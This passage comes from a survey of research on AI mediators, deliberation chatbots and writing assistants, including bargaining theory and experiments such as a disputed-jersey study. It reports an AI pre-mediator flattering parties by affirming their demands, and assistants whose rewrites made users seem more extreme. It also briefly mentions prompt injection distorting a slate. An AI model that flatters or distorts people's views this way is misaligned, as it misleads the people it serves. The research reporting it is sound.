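Fish and colleagues propose a check that doesn't rely on the model being right. Participants would write their own statements and vote on them alongside the slate, and the organizers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement turned out to be a better alternative for a large group. This would catch a slate that a prompt injection had distorted, provided participants voted honestly.

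No published experiment appears to test whether people would manipulate such a system when they had something to win. The participants in the 2024 experiments had little reason to lie, because no decision depended on the outcome. In the minimum-wage study, the students who drafted policies competed for $50 bonuses, but the people whose support counted had nothing at stake.

Evidence from other settings suggests that people would behave differently if lying earned them money. According to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), earlier studies found that a substantial number of workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform gave false answers about their demographics, experience or devices to get better-paid tasks. The Habermas Machine's developers recruited participants from a similar platform. Those participants' apparent sincerity may therefore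 be due more to the lack of a reward for lying than to the machine, and Tessler and colleagues say it is an open question whether people would act in good faith when the political stakes are real.

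## AI mediators in disputes and bargaining

People who negotiate can usually gain by hiding what they want. Suppose a builder has left a kitchen half finished and the homeowner is withholding the last payment. The homeowner has a baby due next month and would pay extra to have the work done by then, but pretends to be in no hurry because the builder would charge more for speed. The builder is short of cash and hides it because the homeowner would offer less. Either can also walk away, by hiring someone else or going to court, and will reject any settlement that is worse than doing so. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did not face that choice, since they lost nothing if they disliked the group statement.

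The builder and the homeowner would both do well if the builder finished this month and the homeowner paid the same day. Each would give way on the issue that matters less to them to get the one that matters more, a trade negotiators call logrolling. Logrolling requires at least two issues that the parties value differently, and they have to discover the trade while each tries not to reveal too much.

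*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) defines mediation as a voluntary, private process in which a neutral person helps the parties reach their own settlement. Unlike a judge or an arbitrator, a mediator therefore can't impose terms. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used a guide from Canada's Department of Justice, which lists 13 things mediators do. They encourage the parties to exchange information, narrow the issues, shift attention from the past to the future, and help each side judge realistically what will happen if they don't settle. When talks are stuck, they may meet each party alone. Some also propose terms, which is known as evaluative mediation, while others leave all proposals to the parties.

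Disputes tend to be harder to settle than new deals. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) explain in *KODIS* that deal-makers are focused on a possible gain and can find another partner, while disputants are focused on a past wrong and are already tied to each other. Anger can win concessions in deal-making, but in a dispute it tends to provoke more anger.

### What no mediator can guarantee

The clearest limit on mediators comes from economic theory. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller who owns one object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range and the probabilities of the other's value. The two values are independent, the ranges overlap, and every value within them is possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no bargaining procedure can then meet all four of these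 conditions:

- Each person does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Each person, knowing their own value, can expect to do at least as well as by refusing to take part.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Nobody else puts in money.

The condition about honesty still covers ordinary haggling, in which people bluff, because of a result called the revelation principle. A mediator could ask each person privately for their true value, work out how that person would have bluffed, and bluff on their behalf. The outcome would be the same as in the original haggling, and neither person would have a reason to lie to the mediator. Any limit on procedures that give people no reason to lie therefore applies to all procedures, including a conversation with a fluent AI system.

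An example shows how large the loss is. Suppose that the object is a used motorcycle, and that the seller's value C and the buyer's value V are each equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. With £1,000 as the unit, both lie between 0 and 1, and a sale creates a gain of V − C. To keep people honest, the procedure has to let buyers with high values and sellers with low ones keep part of the gain, because they could otherwise get a better price by lying. Averaged over all the sales that take place, these rewards come to at least 1 − V for the buyer and C for the seller. The gains have to cover them:

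average of (V − C) ≥ average of (1 − V + C)

Collecting the terms gives

average of (V − C) ≥ 1/2.

So the average sale has to create a gain of at least £500. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be only £333, or 1/3 in units of £1,000. To raise the average, the procedure has to exclude the sales with the smallest gains. If it allows a sale only when V exceeds C by at least g, the average gain is (1 + 2g)/3, which reaches 1/2 when g is 1/4. Under the best feasible procedure, the motorcycle is therefore sold only if it is worth at least £250 more to the buyer than to the seller.

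| | Every worthwhile sale | Best feasible procedure | Procedure that maximizes a broker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap at which they trade | £0 | £250 | £500 |
| Chance of a sale | 50% | 28% | 12.5% |
| Average gain per pair, including pairs that don't trade | £167 | £141 | £83 |

The average gain falls from 1/6 to 9/64, so the best procedure captures 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain. Seven out of every 16 worthwhile sales fail, but they are the least valuable ones. The last column describes a broker who controls the only channel for trade and takes as much profit as possible. This broker blocks still more sales, and the total gain, including the broker's profit, is half the maximum. Companies that charge for AI mediation rarely have that much control, but a mediator's interests can differ from the parties' even when it favours neither of them.

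A simple procedure, described in Crawford's *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2015), can reach the £141. The buyer and the seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers two thirds of V plus £83, and the seller asks for two thirds of C plus £250. If the motorcycle is worth £600 to the buyer and £400 to the seller, the buyer offers £483 and the seller asks for £517. They don't trade, although both would have gained from a sale at £500.

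A mediator can escape the limit only by relaxing one of the theorem's conditions. One way is to bring in outside money, but making every worthwhile sale possible would take an average subsidy of £167 per pair, as much as all the gains from trade. Another is to force people to take part even when they expect to lose. A third is to know enough about their preferences in advance. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 works perfectly because the only worthwhile sale is between a seller whose value is 1 and a buyer whose value is 3, and both would accept it.

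The theorem also assumes that people bargain as well as their interests allow, so a mediator may be able to help those who don't. Crawford considers traders who assume that the other side names prices at random. They hold out for too much and trade only when the gap is at least £500. A procedure that makes it in their interest to be honest brings that minimum back down to £250. People who make other predictable mistakes hold out for less, and can then do better than the theorem's limit. When people bargain over the price of a single object, then, a mediator can help those who bargain badly but can't guarantee that shrewd and secretive people make every worthwhile deal. Disputes over several issues allow more trades, but also give people more preferences to lie about.

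### The disputed jersey

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) is the most direct test of an AI mediator's effect on joint gains. Its task comes from KODIS, a collection of disputes involving 4,061 people from more than 75 countries. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller refuses a refund, saying the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a negative review of the other. They must settle four issues: the refund (none, partial or full), the buyer's review, the seller's review, and who apologizes.

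The KODIS disputes had no mediator, and most were between two people. Hale and Gratch added mediators and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the buyer in every dispute. They explain that they used a model because talks usually fail when a seller answers an angry buyer with anger, and many human buyers don't show anger. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller and randomly assigned them to an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The 50 human mediators came from the same crowdsourcing platform as the sellers and had no professional training.

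The AI mediator used two OpenAI models. After each message, GPT-5 mini rated from 1 to 10 how much the dispute needed a mediator, and if the rating was above 7, GPT-5 wrote a message. Human mediators had the same instructions, which were to let the parties settle matters themselves if possible and to step in over insults, deadlock, misunderstandings or unreasonable demands. After eight messages, either party could propose a final deal or walk away.

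Everyone earned $3.50. Sellers could earn up to $3 more, depending on how much they got of what they wanted. Human mediators could earn an extra $1.50 to $3 if the parties settled, depending on how much of the possible joint gain the settlement achieved. If either party walked away, nobody received a bonus.

### How the experiment scored a settlement

Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues according to how much each issue mattered to them. The AI buyer always used the average weights of the buyers in KODIS. The seller weights below are averages from Hale and Gratch's experiment.

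| Issue | Buyer wants | Weight | Seller wants | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | A full refund | 57 | No refund | 38.9 |
| Seller's review | To have it removed | 16 | To keep it up | 15.7 |
| Buyer's review | To keep it up | 14 | To have it removed | 30.3 |
| Apology | To receive one | 13 | To receive one | 15.1 |

A person's score is the sum of each weight multiplied by how far that person got their way, from 0 to 1. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both. Adding the two scores gives the joint points. With the average weights, some possible outcomes are:

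| Outcome | Buyer | Seller | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party walks away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They agree to change nothing | 14 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| Partial refund, both reviews stay up | 42.5 | 35.2 | 77.7 |
| Partial refund, both reviews removed | 44.5 | 49.8 | 94.3 |
| Full refund, both reviews removed | 73 | 30.3 | 103.3 |
| Partial refund, both reviews removed, both apologize | 57.5 | 64.9 | 122.4 |
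| Full refund, both reviews removed, both apologize | 86 | 45.4 | 131.4 |

Removing both reviews is a joint gain because both people score higher than if both reviews stay up. Replacing a partial refund with a full one raises the total by 9 points, but the buyer gains 28.5 and the seller loses 19.5. A mediator who aimed for the most joint points would still recommend the full refund. Adding up the two scores also assumes that a point means as much to one person as to the other. The Habermas Machine's designers preferred rankings because of this assumption.

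The zero scores for walking away matter even more. If the parties agree to change nothing, the average seller scores 54.6. If someone walks away, the seller still has the money and both reviews are still up, but the seller scores 0. Almost any deal in the experiment is therefore better than none. A real seller who could leave with the money might judge a settlement against 54.6 rather than 0, and would then reject the one with the highest joint score, which gives the seller 45.4. The partial refund with both reviews removed and two apologies would still leave both people better off than changing nothing. Real sellers may also fear a lawsuit or more bad reviews, which would make them more willing to settle.

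Hale and Gratch measure how much two people could gain by trading issues with a formula for integrative potential. It compares their lists of weights, b for the buyer and s for the seller:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

The product b · s multiplies the two weights for each issue and adds up the results, and |b| is the square root of the sum of the buyer's squared weights. If the two people care about the issues in the same proportions, IP is 0. If they care about entirely different issues, it is 1. For the average weights,

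IP = 1 − 3,089 / (62.2 × 53.9) ≈ 0.08.

The average buyer and seller therefore have little to trade, because both care most about the refund. A seller who put all 100 points on removing the buyer's review would have an IP of about 0.77. That seller would score 100 from a full refund with both reviews removed, and the buyer would still score 73. However, the formula can miss deals that satisfy both people. If each cared only about receiving an apology, IP would be 0, even though both could apologize and get everything they wanted.

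### What the AI mediator changed

The AI mediator didn't clearly help more people to settle:

| Condition | Disputes | Settled | Ended in a walk-away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 29 | 26 (47.3%) |
| No mediator | 59 | 27 | 32 (54.2%) |
| Human mediator | 50 | 21 | 29 (58.0%) |

Differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.53). If AI mediation really cuts walk-aways by seven percentage points compared with no mediator, an experiment would need roughly 800 disputes in each condition to have a good chance of detecting it.

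The evidence on emotion is stronger. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored how much of each emotion a message expressed, and Hale and Gratch compared the seller's messages just before and just after the mediator wrote. With an AI mediator, anger, fear and sadness together fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. They didn't fall significantly with a human mediator or without one, and the difference between the three conditions was significant (p = 0.01). To check whether sellers might have calmed down after a heated moment anyway, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have stepped in during the disputes without a mediator. Sellers showed no significant drop at those points, which suggests that the AI's messages had an effect. Compassion and joy rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with the AI, but the difference between the conditions wasn't significant.

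The model's emotion scores are uncertain. When people rated 50 of the sellers' messages, their ratings correlated moderately with the model's for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). Being calmer also doesn't necessarily leave a seller better off.

The AI's advantage over human mediators in joint points seemed to grow as integrative potential rose, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The increase was significant for the sellers' own points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyers' (p = 0.16). This analysis excluded disputes without a mediator, so it doesn't show that AI mediation creates more value than no mediation. Walk-aways counted as zero points, so the result could reflect better deals, more deals, or both.

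The mediators differed much more clearly in what they wrote. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to step in, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The AI's suggestions were also more concrete. In one, it asked the parties to choose between two packages. In the first, the buyer would apologize briefly in return for 20% store credit and the removal of the seller's review. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey at their own expense for a full refund, and both would post neutral updates. A human mediator in the same position wrote that something would have to be given up if no refund was possible. Store credit and return postage weren't among the four issues, so the AI was adding things to trade, as a good negotiator might, although they earned nobody any points.

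But the mediators, human and AI, could see both parties' weights. This removes the hardest part of the problem, and it is the kind of prior knowledge that lets a mediator escape Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit. It also makes the best deal easy to find, because the four issues allow only 48 possible settlements and a spreadsheet could rank them all from the weights. Software did similar work long before language models. Tan and colleagues mention Family_Winner, which uses game theory and repeated offers to help people divide what they are disputing. The AI's achievement in the jersey experiment was to put good trades into words that an angry person might listen to, and it clearly did this better than untrained people with the same information.

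Finding the trade may not be enough to settle a dispute. In one case, the buyer of a jersey was a language model. With help from a human mediator, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and the buyer accepted that part. The seller also wanted an apology, which the buyer refused to give unless the seller admitted a mistake, even though apologizing would not have lowered the buyer's score. The seller lost patience, and the dispute ended in a walk-away.

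The AI buyer is the other main weakness. More than half of the experiment's unmediated disputes ended in a walk-away, compared with about one in five in KODIS, even though KODIS paid people $0.70 when talks failed and Hale and Gratch paid no bonus. The buyer therefore probably made these disputes unusually hard to settle, and sellers may respond to a mediator differently when their opponent is a person. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that their findings may not apply to disputes between two people, or to comparisons with trained mediators.

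### Earlier tests, with and without live disputants

Before that experiment, most researchers had tested AI mediators on disputes that were invented, simulated or already over. Tan and colleagues wrote 50 disputes of four messages each, and no live disputants took part. People and GPT-4o each chose a type of intervention and then wrote a message to the parties. In blind comparisons, evaluators rated the model's message better than the human's in 60% of cases and at least as good in 84%. They rated its choice of intervention at least as good in 62%.

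The human writers were co-authors on the paper and had no experience of mediation. Evaluators who aren't in the dispute may also reward tact over substance. In one case, someone wanted an embarrassing photo taken off social media. The human writer told the other person to delete it because keeping it up was illegal. The model suggested posting a different picture that both found funny, and the evaluator preferred the model's message. Tan and colleagues report that evaluators marked people down for assigning blame or proposing very specific solutions. Doing so may not be a mediator's job, but the person in the photo had asked for a specific solution.

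Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, had GPT read recorded KODIS disputes and decide when it would have stepped in. They expanded this work in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, which covers 1,782 disputes between two people. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model rated the need for a mediator at 5.51 on average in disputes that later failed and 3.16 in those that ended in a settlement, so it could recognize trouble from the conversation. Of 106 outside raters, 71 thought its intervention would be more effective than an untrained person's, and 35 preferred the person's. Because the disputes were already over, nobody knows how the disputants would have responded.

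The same paper reports 98 live disputes in which a human mediated between two other people. The researchers later compared what each mediator had done with what a language model would have done. Outcomes were better when the mediator had acted more like the model. This is encouraging, but it is only a correlation. Skilled mediators may happen to act like the model, or some parties may have been easier both to mediate well and to reconcile.

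Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, used language models to play the disputants as well as the mediator. They generated more than 14,000 simulated mediations from the facts of 330 real civil disputes in a database of China's Supreme People's Court. Each simulated party followed one of five strategies, ranging from competing to giving in. The researchers recorded satisfaction separately from acceptance, because a party may accept a settlement that leaves it unhappy. They found patterns that match what sociologists call surface-level consensus. Such simulations let researchers change one factor at a time, which confidential mediation rarely allows, but the simulated parties have nothing at stake, unlike real disputants.

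Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, study compromises among many parties writing one document, such as a community's constitution. Each party has an ideal text, and the system uses text embeddings to measure how far apart two texts are. Each party starts as its own coalition. The mediator repeatedly picks two coalitions and proposes a text between their positions, closer to the larger one's. Members vote on whether to move to the proposed text, and the process stops when one coalition has a majority.

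For a simple version with numbers, suppose that three people want a budget of £10 million, one wants £14 million, and the current budget is £16 million. The mediator proposes the weighted average:

(3 × 10 + 1 × 14) / 4 = £11 million

In the basic model, people accept any proposal that is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. Suppose three people want a budget of £10 million, a fourth wants £14 million, and the current budget is £16 million. If a mediator proposes the average, £11 million, the three accept because it is only £1 million from their ideal. The fourth refuses because it is £3 million from theirs, while the current budget is only £2 million away. All four would accept £13 million, so averaging positions can miss a deal that everyone prefers to the status quo. The model also assumes that the mediator knows everyone's ideal. Briman and colleagues found in simulations that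 groups reached a text with majority support, but no live people took part.

### When the mediator has to find out what people want

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested part of what the jersey experiment assumed away. They built an AI system for pre-mediation, the private conversation a mediator may have with each party before bringing them together. Mediators often skip it. In a survey they cite, 34% of mediators in civil cases and 61% in family cases had no substantive conversation with the parties before the session.

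The system runs on GPT-4o and is split into modules. One estimates what the person wants and feels, another conducts the conversation, and a third checks each reply before the person sees it. Afterwards, a fourth writes a report for a human mediator. In the main experiment, 38 students imagined a dispute with two fictional flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes, 20 with the AI and 18 with a professional human mediator. The AI had no information about what the flatmates wanted.

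In a rare comparison with professional mediators, the AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals. Trust in the mediator rose by a similar amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a human. Confidence that the outcome would be good for everyone also rose by a similar amount in both groups.

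But the AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed what the student had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for human mediators. Students who talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 on average), while those who talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). If an AI privately assures each party that their demands are reasonable, the parties may arrive at the joint session further apart. In a second experiment, researchers instructed the AI to challenge vague answers and ask how the flatmates might see things, which cut its rate of affirmation to 16.8%.

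The students had no reason to mislead the mediator, since no real flatmate could gain from what they revealed and no money depended on the result. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can learn what a candid person wants, but not whether it could learn what the homeowner with the unfinished kitchen is trying to hide. It also ended before any negotiation, so there were no settlements to score.

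### Real disputes

Companies and courts have begun to use AI in real disputes, but mostly to support mediation rather than to mediate. In Singapore, people with cases before the Small Claims Tribunals have been able to use a generative AI tool since December 2, 2025. According to Mothership's *Making small claims at S'pore State Courts* (2025), it summarizes the main issues, arguments and evidence. Singapore Courts suggest that this may help the parties understand each other's situation better and settle amicably. In the 2020 agenda's terms, the tool addresses ignorance, but it doesn't propose a settlement or receive confidential positions.

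Stanford Law School (2026) announced in April that it is working with the Los Angeles Superior Court and the company ODR.com to develop and test online dispute resolution for debt and family cases. The American Arbitration Association has launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. Arbitration avoids part of the bargaining problem because an arbitrator decides the case and doesn't need both sides to prefer the result to walking away.

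Dyspute.ai, a US company, sells something closer to an AI mediator. In January 2026 it released the second version of Adri, which is available around the clock and doesn't require the parties to be online at the same time, according to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026). The company has since switched from selling to consumers to selling to mediation providers. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* reports that the company's pilots were only beginning to produce data from real cases, and that the company expected courts to wait for those results. Providers have asked for a more evaluative mediator, which the company has so far declined to build. The AI in the jersey experiment tended to be evaluative without being told to, which may be a problem for a provider that promises to leave the terms to the parties.

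As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have had an AI mediate between two live people with conflicting interests and compared their joint gains with those of people who had a human mediator or none. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard describes a preregistered experiment in which people negotiate with each other, but the AI coaches them during the talks rather than mediating. A trial of mediation would also need to hide each side's preferences from the mediator, pay people according to what they obtain, and let them keep what they already have if they walk away.

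## AI aids for people who talk to each other

Some AI tools assist people who talk directly to each other. They help someone think before a discussion, suggest how to word a message, or keep a group talking. In contrast, people using the Habermas Machine write only to the machine, and Tessler and colleagues accept that this may do little to build trust among participants.

Suppose two neighbours are arguing over a shared driveway. If a mediator reads both accounts and proposes a parking rota, they may accept it, but mostly they learn that the mediator writes good proposals. If a tool instead helps one of them ask why the other needs the space on Tuesdays, the answer and any goodwill come from the neighbour, and they may also handle the next quarrel themselves. But a tool that writes every message for them would give them little practice and leave each unsure whether the other's courtesy was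 real.

### Reflecting with a chatbot before a discussion

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, report an experiment with 1,173 people in the United States, who formed 391 groups of three. Each person read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies:

- ending federal funding for public broadcasters
- requiring people to work, volunteer or study to keep Medicaid, a public health programme for people on low incomes
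- letting local police use live facial recognition in public

The researchers then randomly assigned people to spend seven minutes discussing the policy with a chatbot, answering similar questions in writing on their own, or watching an unrelated video. Afterwards, each group discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without AI.

The chatbot was instructed not to persuade anyone. It helped people state their main reason, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. For example, one participant thought that people who want government help should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how the Medicaid requirement would work in practice, and the participant admitted having no idea. It then asked how the principle applied if people need to be healthy to work. In the group discussion, the participant pointed out that the policy might be unfair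 to people with health problems.

To measure the quality of the discussions, Li and colleagues adapted the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme that political scientists devised for coding political debate. A language model scored every relevant message on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0: ignores what others said | 1: responds to it |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives at least two complete justifications |
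| Content of justification | Appeals to one group's interests | Appeals to the common good |
| Respect for groups | 0: only negative about those affected | 2: says something positive |
| Respect for demands | 0: only negative about others' proposals | 2: says something positive |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position | 2: proposes a compromise on the policy |

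A group's score is the average total for its messages. To compare the conditions, the researchers used Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores:

| Comparison | All groups | Groups with both sides | One-sided groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot against writing alone | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Writing alone against video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

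A d of 0.31 is a small to moderate effect. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, and a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time. The difference was 0.23 points on an index whose six numbered dimensions alone add up to 13. Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with two pairs of participants whose scores differ by 1.73 and 3.60 points, which makes the chatbot look far more effective than it was on average.

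The benefit appeared in the 303 groups that included both supporters and opponents of the policy. Only 88 groups were one-sided, too few to rule out a modest benefit among them. It is also unclear which qualities improved. No single quality rose significantly compared with the video, and only the level of justification did compared with writing alone.

The same model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so people who picked up the chatbot's way of arguing might have scored higher just for sounding like the model. As a check, human raters scored 108 messages. Their total scores correlated fairly well with the model's (0.70), but their scores for respect towards groups barely did (0.05).

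The experiment did not measure whether groups reached agreement. Nobody asked them to adopt a joint position, and the outcome had no consequences. One participant suggested requiring only 10 to 15 hours of low-impact volunteering from people who are ill or injured, which could have been a joint gain. Such a proposal would raise the group's score on the index whether or not anyone accepted it. A group that reached agreement quickly in a few blunt messages would score poorly.

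Opinions did move closer together during the discussion. The gap between a group's most extreme members narrowed by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale when members had first used the chatbot, 0.45 when they had written alone and 0.37 when they had watched the video. The main results don't include a test of whether these figures differ by more than chance.

A chatbot that makes people reconsider could also steer them. During the reflection stage, 30.1% of those who talked to the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. The other two groups caught up during the discussion, and by the end ratings in all three conditions had moved by 0.73 to 0.79 points, in the same direction on average. The chatbot therefore seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway. This is reassuring,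 but it covers only one carefully instructed chatbot and three policies. Li and colleagues caution that a chatbot designed to be neutral could still sway opinion unintentionally, and that ordinary commercial models are built to answer questions rather than ask them.

### Suggesting what to say

Other assistants work during the conversation. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an October 2022 experiment in which 1,574 Americans discussed gun regulation online with someone who disagreed with them. The experiment was designed to give one person in half of the pairs an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3. At the first message longer than four words, and at every other turn after that, the assistant offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and one was more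 polite. The writer could send any of them, edit them or keep the original. People accepted two thirds of the suggestions.

The assistant mostly benefited the person who didn't have it. People whose partner had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher, mainly on how understood and respected they felt. Their willingness to hear and respect opponents in general, which Argyle and colleagues call democratic reciprocity, rose by about 2.5 points. It rose by about 6 points in conversations that ran to the planned length, but only 44% of participants had one of those. People who used the assistant did not rate the conversation higher, although their democratic reciprocity rose about as much as their partners'. Neither person's views on guns changed more than in conversations without the assistant.

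This is progress on communication when people feel unheard, but it is less useful when they suspect each other of bluffing. "I can see you care a lot about this issue" takes almost no effort to send, and even less with an assistant. Such a message is cheap talk in the 2020 agenda's terms, and it may lose its effect once people expect everyone to have such an assistant.

No direct replication of the experiment appears to have come out by early December 2026, but other researchers have extended the idea. In *Relational AI*, Claggett, Kraut and Shirado (2025) had 482 people chat with someone who shared their views or someone who didn't, then play a game that measured cooperation. AI suggestions that matched people's own views and style widened the gap between how well they cooperated with allies and with opponents. People who received "relational" suggestions, whose style took the partner into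 account, cooperated with opponents as much as with allies. This result matters more for the 2020 agenda than higher ratings do, because it concerns what people did after talking.

Suggestions can also affect whom people choose to talk to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), 711 people discussed controversial topics in small groups over four three-minute rounds and could change groups after each round. Sorting by opinion was measured with a correlation that is positive when people share groups with others who agree with them and about zero when they mix at random. The correlation fell by 0.135 with relational suggestions, but stayed level or rose slightly without assistance. Only 6.4% of people changed their minds, so the difference came mostly from which people stayed together.

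Suggestions based only on a person's own view did not reduce sorting, and opinions in different groups drifted further apart than without assistance. But the researchers had told the assistant in that version to reinforce the person's stance "even if it is divisive", so an ordinary writing assistant might do less harm.

### When better wording changes the message

People seldom correct what an assistant writes for them. In the experiment by Huq and colleagues, participants made no edits to 96.3% of the suggestions they adopted. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals and could then edit AI-written versions to reflect their opinions. They made changes only 23% of the time, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

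More than 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. Writers came across as more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points) with AI than without it. Most writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme, but warning writers about this effect in a follow-up study did not make them edit more or choose the AI version less often. The distortions were smaller, but still clear, when the model started from the writer's full paragraph, which is closest to what a rewriting assistant does.

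Argyle and colleagues checked that their assistant had not changed the topics people discussed. That check would miss a change in how strongly someone seemed to hold a view. In a negotiation, one side could come to believe that the other's position is harder than it is, and both could miss a compromise they would accept. However, the paragraphs in the study by Röttger and colleagues were not replies to anyone, and an assistant designed to sound conciliatory might instead make views seem softer than they are.

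### Facilitation chatbots

A facilitation chatbot joins a discussion to keep it going or to bring in missing views. Much of the work on these chatbots builds on the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954. *Unveiling the Power of AI* explains that, under this hypothesis, contact between groups can reduce prejudice if they have equal status, share goals, cooperate and have the support of authorities or custom. A blog post, *Chatbots Can Help To Calm Intergroup Conflicts*, quotes researchers who tested a chatbot on the discussion platform D-Agree. They found that people in discussions with the chatbot took part more and showed less prejudice and anxiety towards other ethnic groups than a control group did.

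*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a lighter aid, a tool that recommends comments to users of the participation platform adhocracy+. The tool increased participation and improved users' opinion of the discussion without making them feel less autonomous. But facilitation did not make groups more satisfied in the charity experiment from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*.

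A chatbot can also speak for people who aren't there. In *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, 2026), students worked on a task while either talking to a chatbot that represented another group's views or reading a document about them. The chatbot seemed to reduce anxiety about the other group and improve perspective-taking, but the evidence shows only a tendency. The document, rather than the chatbot, encouraged students to want future contact with the group. A chatbot that represents absent people may therefore be a poor way to encourage others to meet them.

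### Learning to manage without the tool

The 2020 agenda treats teaching as part of communication. A tool that teaches cooperation should leave people better at it after they stop using the tool. The reflection chatbot's effect lasted at least ten minutes, since it improved discussions in which it was absent. Argyle and colleagues found no lasting effect when they contacted their participants again nearly three months later. However, they had tested only a single short conversation, and regular practice might do more.

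Huq and colleagues also tried replacing the suggestions with a written instruction to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and sound cooperative. Messages became slightly more positive, but people sorted themselves by opinion as much as they did without help. Apparently, knowing the advice was not enough for people to follow it well. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested the instruction the following May and did not randomize it alongside the other conditions.

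People who received relational suggestions wrote fewer messages of their own, which could be an early sign of dependence. The messages they wrote themselves were more positive than those of people without assistance. They may have been learning from the suggestions, or just responding to friendlier messages from others. Withdrawing the suggestions halfway through would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment provided them in all four rounds.

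Agora, the system students used to draft policies about the minimum wage and hiring, is explicitly a training tool. Ravi and colleagues built it from voice interviews in which an AI asked 90 people about their lives and opinions. When a student submits a draft, GPT-4.1 uses each interview to predict that person's support for it, from 0 to 100. The student can click on a person to hear a 60- to 90-second recording of their reasons, then revise the draft and see how the predictions change.

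The predictions matched the interviewees' own answers 82% of the time, but Ravi and colleagues checked this only for two opening proposals, one of them a $30 minimum wage. The interviews had covered both subjects, so the predictions may often have only restated opinions the interviewees had already expressed. Predicting how the same person would react to a new exemption or subsidy is harder, and nobody asked the interviewees about the students' drafts. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and found that the model "acted like it never existed".

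Students who could hear the reasons rated their understanding of other people at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.72 for those who saw only the distribution of support (d = 0.82). The effect is large, but it comes from self-reports by 44 students. If half were in each condition, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true effect smaller than about d = 0.6, and studies this small tend to overestimate the effects they detect. Differences in self-reported problem-solving, interest, feedback and internal deliberation were not significant.

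The study lasted one session of 30 to 45 minutes, and the students never had to reach a consensus with another person. Some of what they learned may have been how to raise the model's score.

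## Large groups and AI representatives

The tools described so far mostly serve two people or a small group, while public decisions affect thousands or millions. The main practical benefit that developers promise from AI mediation is scale. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues repeat the 2024 Habermas Machine paper's judgement that the opportunity lies less in outperforming human mediators than in making deliberation quick, fair and scalable.

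### Fishkin's trilemma

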